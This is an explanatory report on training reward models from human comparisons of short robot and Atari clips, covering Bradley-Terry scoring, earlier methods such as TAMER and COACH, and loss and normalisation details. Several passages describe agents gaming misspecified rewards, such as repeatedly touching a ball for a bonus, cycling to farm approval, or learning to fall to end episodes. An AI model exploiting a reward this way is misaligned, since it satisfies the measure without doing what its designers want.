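# Learning a reward model from human comparisons of short clips of behaviour

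## Why learn a reward from comparisons instead of writing one?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the rewards, but a neural network called a reward model can instead learn it from people. They watch pairs of short video clips of the agent and pick the better clip in each pair, and the reward model learns to assign rewards that explain their choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this idea to modern deep-learning agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers later used a version of it to train chatbots.

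One of the behaviours taught from human comparisons was a backflip, performed by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. This report uses the backflip as its example for nearly everything that follows.

### The parts of the problem

At each step the simulator gives the agent an observation, which for Hopper is a list of eleven numbers giving the robot's height, its tilt, the angles of its joints and various speeds. The agent responds with an action, which for Hopper is three motor commands, one per joint. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions recorded while the policy runs.

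The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. Most researchers discount later rewards a little, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return as

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts. With $\gamma$ near 1, distant rewards keep almost all their weight. A backflip needs the long view, because crouching before the jump achieves nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.995 for their simulated robots, so a reward 100 steps away still counted for about 61% of its face value.

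Two more quantities turn up constantly. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows policy $\pi$. The related quantity $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and only then goes back to following $\pi$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s).$$

Suppose Hopper is in a crouch, from which its current policy earns 10 on average. If pushing off hard now would raise that average to 14, pushing off has an advantage of +4. An action that leads to a fall might have an advantage of −6. The advantages in a state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, always sum to zero, because an action can only be better than the policy's average if some other action is worse. Many training algorithms work by making actions with positive advantage more likely.

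None of this machinery contains any notion of a backflip. Whatever the agent learns about backflips has to come in through the reward.

### Writing the reward by hand

The obvious reward is 1 for a completed backflip and 0 for everything else. This reward is correct but nearly useless at the start of training. The agent begins with random motor commands, which do not produce backflips, so every reward is zero and no action looks better than any other. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward.

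The usual remedy is to reward progress as well, which is called reward shaping, but the added reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again forever instead of playing the match. One way to prevent this is to give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If touching the ball has potential 1 and not touching it has potential 0, the agent earns $\gamma$ on contact and loses 1 on the next step when it backs off. Discounting shrinks that loss to $\gamma$, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. This method makes a goal easier to reach if the original reward was right, but it doesn't help a designer who cannot state the goal.

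What does a hand-written backflip reward look like in practice? OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, includes one. In words instead of code, the reward at each step is

$$\text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{joint effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed}),$$

where joint effort is the sum, over the three joints, of motor command times joint speed. Nothing here mentions landing on the foot. Nothing explains why height should get 0.3 and not 0.5, either. The researchers needed two hours to write it, and although the robot did flip, they judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip they got from human feedback, which took under an hour of a person's time.

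The backflip is only one behaviour, and the people who judged elegance had built the new method. Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would hand-engineer a reward for their new behaviours, but this slightly overstates the difficulty, since OpenAI had a working hand-written reward for the backflip after two hours. The case for learning a reward is stronger for harder tasks, such as their examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to express "the egg is properly scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and with any simple approximation, the agent could satisfy the formula while ruining the egg.

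In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) still describe reward design as informal trial and error, in which practitioners write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They note that people make mistakes in reward design even in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

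### Showing the agent what to do

If a person can perform the task, recorded demonstrations can replace a hand-written reward. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and the agent trains on that reward.

Hopper has one leg and three motors, so a person can't demonstrate a backflip for it with their own body, and steering the motors by hand is probably harder than writing the reward formula. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. Even where a demonstration is possible, it can take a lot of time and skill. But most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, and the method depends on judging behaviour being easier than demonstrating it.

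### Why not let people give the rewards directly?

Having a person watch the agent and reward every step is impractical because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Even learning the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated time, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

The person who taught the backflip answered about 900 queries. Each query showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person judged about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of what the agent did. The reward model learns from these judgments and then produces a number for every step, including those no person saw. DeepMind (2017), whose safety team worked on the project with OpenAI, presented this as the break with classic reinforcement learning: the agent trains on the output of a network instead of rewards it collects from the environment. However, the agent then optimises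 an estimate of what people want, and the estimate can be wrong for behaviour that nobody judged.

### Comparing and scoring

People could also train a reward model by scoring single clips, say from 0 to 10. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially on the robotics tasks. A score depends on what else the rater has seen. A rater might give a clumsy half-turn a 7 in the first ten minutes, when every other clip shows the robot lying on its side, and a 3 an hour later, when the other clips are better. At both times, the rater would still prefer the half-turn to lying on its side.

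Scores seem to contain at least as much information as comparisons, because sorting the scores recovers the comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment either to give numbers or to pick the larger item of each pair, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

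| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
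| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and less error-prone in every task, although "error" for taglines and search results, which have no right answer, means disagreement between participants. The seemingly watertight argument fails because people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Shah and colleagues still do not conclude that comparing is always better. A score carries more information than the single bit in a comparison, so which works better depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are. They advise collecting a few of each on items where the truth is known, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough. None of their tasks involved watching video of a moving robot.

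Comparisons help the network as well as the people judging the clips. Christiano and colleagues tested this by having the computer supply the true total reward of each clip, which removed human error. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained to predict which clip had the higher total still worked much better than one trained to predict the totals. They suggest that the size of the rewards varies so much that predicting exact numbers is hard. On Atari games, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

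Researchers disagree about whether comparisons are easier to give than ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says they generally are, but Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people reported less mental effort when rating behaviour than when comparing it. They also point out that someone comparing two terrible clips can call them equal but can't say that both are terrible. Part of the disagreement may come from what "rating" means. Sorting a clip into "bad", "neutral" or "good" is easier than choosing a number from 0 to 100, and it requires watching only one clip instead of the two needed for a comparison. So the evidence against rating is decent for fine numerical scores but much weaker for a few coarse categories.

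### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

An agent cannot train on "left clip better". It needs numbers, and something has to turn choices into numbers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why comparisons have stayed popular: they fit neatly into existing probability models of choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

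$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Neural networks more naturally produce scores that can be negative, so, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers usually write the strength as $p = e^{r}$. Dividing through by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

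The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each item has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences. The scores can therefore rank two backflips without showing whether either is good, which is the problem Kharyal and colleagues raise.

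Chess players know this formula already. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. The Elo ratings that chess uses today are closely related. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) gives the chess version as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/400}},$$

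with $\theta$ for a player's rating. It is the same curve on a different scale, and one unit of Bradley-Terry score is worth about 174 Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the points, and one rated 200 above should take 76%.

The model assumes that the odds of judges preferring one clip to another multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule alone is enough to derive the model. Real people may not follow it, since someone might prefer A to B for its height, B to C for its landing, and C to A for some third reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a messier process, and the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device.

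A chess player's rating comes from many games against opponents who have also played many games. If the players fall into two groups that never meet, no calculation can place one group relative to the other. Most clips of Hopper, however, appear in only one comparison, so a table with one rating per clip would be useless. The reward model instead computes a clip's score from what happens in the clip. What it learns about backward rotation from one pair therefore applies to every other clip in which the robot rotates backwards, including clips that nobody has compared.

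In the full method, the agent acts in the simulator and adjusts its policy to maximise predicted reward. People compare pairs of clips of its behaviour. A training process refits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far, and the agent continues with the new rewards.

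## What came before the 2017 method?

Researchers had tried most parts of this loop before 2017, usually on much smaller problems. In one early system, a person watched the agent live and pressed a key to approve or disapprove of what it had just done, instead of making comparisons.

### Pressing a key while the agent acts

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER. A human trainer presses one of two keys to give a positive or negative number $h$. The program fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the number the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. After each press, it adjusts the function to reduce the error, $h - \hat H(s,a)$. It makes no change after steps without a press, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted number.

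Like a reward model, $\hat H$ gives each step a number, but a TAMER agent never adds up the numbers it expects in the future, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who approves of Hopper's crouch does so because of the jump that can follow, so the agent doesn't have to work out for itself that crouching helps later. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into ordinary prediction, which is much easier. It also means that $\hat H$ is closer to $Q$ than to a reward, and Knox and Stone acknowledge that the trainer's signal is not an exact replacement for a reward.

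People also react slowly. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and by then a fast agent has already taken another action. In one of their tasks, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to get out. The car acted roughly every 0.15 seconds, so the program spread the credit for each press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which covered two to three actions.

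Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and nineteen used it on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The closest published method that Knox and Stone found cleared 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines policies and keeps the best, reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. So a person could train an agent to a decent level quickly, but progress then stopped. Live feedback also requires the trainer to be present while the agent learns, which is practical for five games of Tetris but not for the backflip.

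### Does approval describe the action or the improvement?

TAMER works best if the trainer gives an action the same rating every time. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green cells, and rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

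The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some participants saw it walk straight through the green cells, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it take the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour. These are the ratings for the first step of that round:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
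| Through the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog behave badly tended to praise the same step that the other two groups punished. Responses varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation above 20, but the difference between the first group and the other two was statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that approval is better seen as an estimate of the advantage, which depends on the current policy. Suppose Hopper can choose among three actions with eventual returns of 2, 5 and 9. If its policy nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. If the policy nearly always picks the best, that same action has an advantage of about −4. The best action's own advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, because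 there is nothing left to improve. This fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although fatigue could also contribute.

Their algorithm, COACH, has no function that predicts feedback. It puts the feedback $f$ straight into the update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If $f$ really is the advantage, this is a standard way of improving a policy.

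Both methods therefore treat approval as a judgement of behaviour, not as a reward to add up over time. Adding it up had caused trouble in earlier work because agents found cycles that earned approval again and again, much like the soccer player touching the ball. The methods differ in whether the judgement is relative to what the agent currently does.

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They first gave it many rewards in quick succession, which added up to one large number. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot trained with TAMER drove off. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. COACH learned all five behaviours they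 tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that combined several skills. However, the trainer was one of the co-authors and used training strategies that COACH supports and TAMER mostly doesn't, so the experiment was more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison.

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", but later work cast doubt on its convergence. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage, as it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for advantage feedback and two other kinds of feedback.

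With a comparison, the program doesn't have to guess the trainer's current standard, because the second piece of behaviour supplies it.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned to comparisons because of the difficulty of training swarms of small robots. An expert can tell whether a swarm is behaving well, but finds it hard to specify each robot's reward or demonstrate the behaviour. They explain that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm and manufacturing tolerances make real robots differ from one another.

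In each round of their method, the robot demonstrates a policy, the expert says whether the new trajectory is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its model of the expert's preferences. The robot then uses the updated model to find a new policy to demonstrate. They tried the method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

The model scores a trajectory as $J(u) = w \cdot u$, where $u$ is a list of numbers describing the trajectory and $w$ is a list of weights. The program searches for small weights that score each preferred trajectory at least 1 point above the other in its pair, with a penalty for each pair where this fails. Like the Bradley-Terry model, this method learns scores from comparisons, but it doesn't give a probability for each choice.

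In the follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), $u$ records the fraction of time the robot spends in each of several kinds of situation. If Hopper is upright for 30% of a trajectory, spinning for 50% and lying down for 20%, then $u = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. With weights of 1, 4 and −2, the score is 1.9. This is compact, which helps when there are only a few answers to learn from, but it loses the order of events. Hopper gets the same score whether it lies down before spinning or after.

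*APRIL* is mainly about which trajectory to show next. Many sets of weights fit the answers given so far, and the program looks for a new trajectory $u$ with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\big],$$

where the average runs over all those sets of weights. A risky trajectory can do well here. If the expert likes it, the robot has found something better, and if not, the robot still has its previous best. Computing this exactly is too expensive, so Akrour and colleagues used an approximation.

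They tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, where the policy sets a drug dose for each of 12 months. The method needed about 15 comparisons on each task to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration. That is few, but no person made any of the comparisons. In the cancer task, a short rule always preferred the trajectory that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, which is more consistent than a human judge would have been.

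Akrour and colleagues later worked with people. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* reports tests in simulation and on the e-puck, a small physical robot. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, has users compare pairs of solutions and allows for users who may not be very competent.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ranked actions instead of policies. From a given state, the agent tries each action and then follows its current policy to the end. Comparing the outcomes gives a ranking of the actions in that state, and label ranking extends it to states the agent has not tried. If the outcomes are typical, the ranking matches the order of the actions' advantages, so it changes with the policy, as COACH's feedback does. Chess was the motivating example because annotated games already contain remarks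 about which moves and positions are better. But a 2011 version of this work used no expert and based its rankings on a known reward.

### Short clips from a shared starting point

Whole trajectories are slow to watch, and a single verdict on a long one doesn't show which part mattered. Akrour and colleagues remark at the end of *APRIL* that an expert may like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it, and they suggest learning preferences about fragments.

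Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had already used comparisons of short clips. Their clips lasted 10 steps on Mountain Car and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, on a bicycle-balancing task. These come very close to the Hopper clips, but the program used them to learn a policy rather than a reward model. This relied on the assumption that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like what that policy would have done.

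To make this precise, let $d(\xi)$ be the average difference, added up step by step, between clip $\xi$ and the clips that the target policy would produce from the same starting state. The probability that the expert prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_j) - d(\xi_i)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how noisy the answers are and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. From the answers the program works out which target policies are plausible, and the agent adopts the most probable one it finds.

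Measuring quality by step-by-step resemblance to a target policy penalises small differences in timing that a person would probably not mind. If Hopper performs a perfect backflip a quarter of a second later than the target policy would have, the clip differs from the target at almost every step and scores badly.

Both clips in a pair also have to begin in the same state, so the program must be able to place the agent in any chosen state. This is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot. The researchers started the bicycle only close to balanced, because most configurations lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, and clips that start there look alike whatever the policy does.

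The method learned the target policy on all four tasks. On Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough and careful selection hardly helped. Again, though, the answers came from a program, which had a near-optimal policy and used the same comparison rule that the method assumed. The experiments show that the method can recover a target policy if people answer this way, but they did not test whether people do.

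### A parallel line in robotics

Grasping is a natural case for a learned reward because robots have no reliable way to measure whether a grasp is good. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a robot learn to grasp while a separate component learned the reward from an expert's judgements of some of its attempts. The choice of attempts to be judged changed as the robot's behaviour changed. The learned reward also carried over to a similar task. Of the earlier systems, this one is perhaps the closest in structure to the 2017 method, since it combines a policy in training, a learned reward and a person who judges only part of the behaviour. But the journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), makes clear that the expert gave ratings, not comparisons.

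Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons to learn how a self-driving car should behave. They treat every possible reward function as a point in a continuous space. Each answer makes some points less plausible, and the program picks the question that should remove the most volume. If each answer halved the remaining volume, ten questions would leave less than a thousandth of it. Real answers are less decisive, but in the driving simulations this approach found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions this way. Sadigh and colleagues then ran a study with real people. Their paper appeared in July 2017, at almost the same time as the work of Christiano and colleagues.

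### Why the earlier methods stayed small

In most of these systems, people decided in advance what the program should pay attention to. On Mountain Car, Wilson and colleagues gave the policy the car's position and speed, plus various powers and products of the two. The TurtleBot had a camera, but MacGlashan and colleagues built its image features by hand around the colours of a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder. *APRIL* was an exception, since its program grouped sensor and motor readings into kinds of situation by itself.

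The problems also had few dimensions. Wilson and colleagues' largest policy had 100 parameters. *APRIL* used policies with up to 397, but they took only two inputs. Hopper has eleven inputs, and an Atari agent sees whole images of the screen. A designer can list the features that matter for a car on a hill, but doing that for every Atari game would require most of the work that learning a reward was supposed to save. Christiano and colleagues had a deep network learn the reward directly from observations and actions. They also let the two clips in a pair start from different states, so the agent no longer needed resets.

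## How is a reward model trained from pairs of short clips?

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The policy process trains Hopper on the reward model's outputs and passes the resulting trajectories to the labelling process, which cuts clips from them and shows the clips to a person in pairs. The fitting process trains the reward model on the person's answers and passes the updated parameters back to the policy process.

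The simulator produces footage much faster than a person can watch it, so the processes run asynchronously and policy training never stops to wait for an answer. In Matthew Rahtz's independent reproduction of the method, *learning from human preferences*, the policy process queues a clip for labelling only if the queue is empty, and otherwise discards it. Answers take human effort, so the labelling process keeps each one until the queue to the fitting process has room. To train an agent on the driving game Enduro, Rahtz spent about an hour labelling 500 pairs of clips from a random policy. The computer then trained the reward model on those answers for half an hour, and the policy for another hour while he kept labelling. With saved labels, the same result took about half an hour in total.

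The processes can also run one after another. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained the policy for a set number of steps, collected labels, trained the reward model for a set number of batches, and repeated the cycle.

### What the person answers

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the labelling screen, which has four buttons under two clips of the game Q*bert: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, not how the agent got into its situation. For example, an Atari agent that played badly during the clip deserved no credit for having three lives left. This instruction matters because the two clips usually start from different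 states.

The system stores the two clips along with the person's answer, which it records as a pair of numbers, $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$. If the person prefers clip 1, $\mu$ is (1, 0), and if they prefer clip 2, it is (0, 1). For a tie, it is (0.5, 0.5). If the person answers "can't tell", the system discards the comparison. A tie is evidence that the clips are about equally good, while "can't tell" is not evidence of anything.

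### From rewards to a probability

The reward model, written $\hat r$, takes in the observation and action at one step and outputs a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives its partial return, which serves as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}}.$$

This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. With two clips, it equals the logistic function of the difference between their partial returns.

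Suppose clip A shows Hopper starting to flip and clip B shows it toppling over. Each clip in this example has three steps, though real clips of the simulated robots have 15 to 60.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Clip B | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Clip A leads by 1, so the model gives it a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$ of being preferred.

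The sum has no discounting, so a reward counts the same anywhere in a clip. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats the judge as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

A plain sum of per-step rewards can express some subtle preferences. Reacher, one of the simulated robots, is an arm that must keep its tip close to a target. According to its instructions, being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A reward that falls with the square of the distance has this property. The average penalty per step is 2 for a clip spent half at distance 0 and half at distance 2, but 1 for a clip spent entirely at distance 1.

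### Measuring the error

Training needs a measure of how badly the reward model predicts the answers. Christiano and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$-\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1).$$

If the person chooses clip A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If they choose clip B, the loss is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two partial returns are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the pairs.

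In this basic version, one careless click can do a lot of damage. Suppose clip A leads by 10, which makes it an obvious winner, and the person hits the wrong key. The model gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the loss is 10, and training will distort the rewards to make the mistake look more likely. People hit the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, half of them landing on each clip:

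$$\hat P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9\,\hat P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05.$$

In the original example, this lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.731 to 0.708 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.345. The change is much bigger in the wrong-key example. No answer can now have a probability below 5%, so the loss can't exceed 3.0. The gradient on the rewards also falls to less than a thousandth of what it was. Rahtz left this adjustment out because he couldn't see a way to implement it that would affect the gradients, but the example shows that it does affect them.

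### Which step gets the credit?

The gradient shows how the loss changes when one of the predicted rewards changes. Without the 10% adjustment, and if the person chose clip A, it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r_t} = \begin{cases} -(1 - \hat P) & \text{for every step of clip A} \\ +(1 - \hat P) & \text{for every step of clip B,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of A. Since $\hat P$ is 0.731, the gradient is −0.269 for each of A's steps and +0.269 for each of B's. Training moves the rewards in the opposite direction, so A's steps all get the same upward push and B's all get the same downward push. It makes no difference which of A's steps contained the good part. The person said that A was better, not why.

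The reward model can only identify which part of a clip people liked by combining many comparisons. Suppose Hopper crouches in both clips, then spins in one and falls in the other. Training raises the predicted reward for the crouch in the winning clip and lowers it for the crouch in the losing clip. These changes roughly cancel, leaving the changes to the rewards for spinning and falling. Over hundreds of pairs, the steps that appear more often in winning clips end up with higher rewards. This requires varied clips. If crouches and spins always appeared together in the labelled clips, the labels could not show which of them people liked.

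Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe this in *PAWS* as a mismatch between training and use. The labels constrain only the sum of the step rewards over a clip, which many different sets of step rewards could produce, but the agent trains on the individual step rewards. Their method scores whole clips and trains the policy to imitate all the actions in a clip, more strongly when the clip's total is higher. It did better than existing methods on simulated robots, with labels generated by a program.

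In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gao, Shi and colleagues looked at the rewards given to individual steps. On a task where a simulated robot arm closes a box, a standard reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a clip and missed the steps that mattered. Their explanation, which slightly overstates the effect, is that the loss stops separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead. In the example, the push is still 0.269 when A leads by 1, but it falls to 0.018 when A leads by 4. In a 50-step clip, an extra 0.08 per step produces that lead of 4, so a reward model can predict the labels well with rewards that are almost flat.

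How much this hurts depends on the task. Gao and colleagues gave more weight to steps that resembled a single expert demonstration. With 100 labels, this raised the success rate at closing the box from 1.6% to 46.8%. At pulling a lever, agents trained with the standard reward model already succeeded 98% of the time, and the weights added almost nothing. These agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without the fresh comparisons that the 2017 method collects during training. Rahtz saw a more encouraging sign in Pong, using synthetic labels based on the game's own rewards. The reward model seemed to give a small positive reward whenever the agent hit the ball, which is useful because hitting the ball comes before scoring.

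### Why the rewards need normalising

As with any Bradley-Terry scores, the loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' partial returns. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $ck$ to the partial return of a $k$-step clip, so the loss stays the same if both clips have $k$ steps. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine whether the typical step deserves a reward of 0 or 100, however many labels are collected.

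The loss depends on the scale of the rewards, although Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both call that scale arbitrary. Doubling every reward in the example would raise the probability of choosing A from 73% to 88%. If people choose A over B only 73% of the time, the lead should be 1, not 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for whole trajectories, showing that noisy comparisons carry information about the sizes of rewards, whereas noise-free comparisons reveal only their order. However, a scale that reflects how consistently people answer won't necessarily suit a reinforcement learning algorithm.

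Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Rescaling let them keep the Atari agent's learning rate and other settings from training with the game's real rewards, instead of adjusting them. Ibarz and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of the reward. They also used a standard deviation of 0.05, which they found by experiment, and repeated the normalisation every 100,000 agent steps.

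The six rewards in the example have a mean of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.197. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.69 for A's first step and −1.35 for B's last. These normalised rewards are suitable for training the policy but not for computing the loss, because they would put A ahead by 5.07 and raise the predicted probability to 99.4% without anyone having given a new answer. According to the *Reward Networks* page of the open-source library imitation, its standard normalisation applies when the policy trains on the rewards, but not when the reward model is being trained.

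### Why every episode has the same length

The standard Hopper simulation ends the episode when the robot falls over, so the undetermined constant could change what the agent learns. Suppose a flipping Hopper earns −0.2 per step and stays up for 100 steps, while a Hopper that throws itself to the ground earns −1 per step and ends the episode after 5. The totals are −20 and −5, so the agent learns to fall. If 1.5 is added to every step's reward, flipping earns 130 and falling earns 2.5, so the agent learns to flip. Both versions of the reward predict the same answers from people. If every episode lasted 100 steps, the constant would add 150 to both totals and could not change which was higher.

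Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a general argument for this. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If it gains 1 point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They found that reward learning from partial returns, with either human or synthetic labels, failed catastrophically in small grid worlds with variable-length episodes unless they added a fix. Normalising the rewards to a mean of zero would not solve the problem, because the agent would then have an incentive to end the episode whenever it expected to do worse than average.

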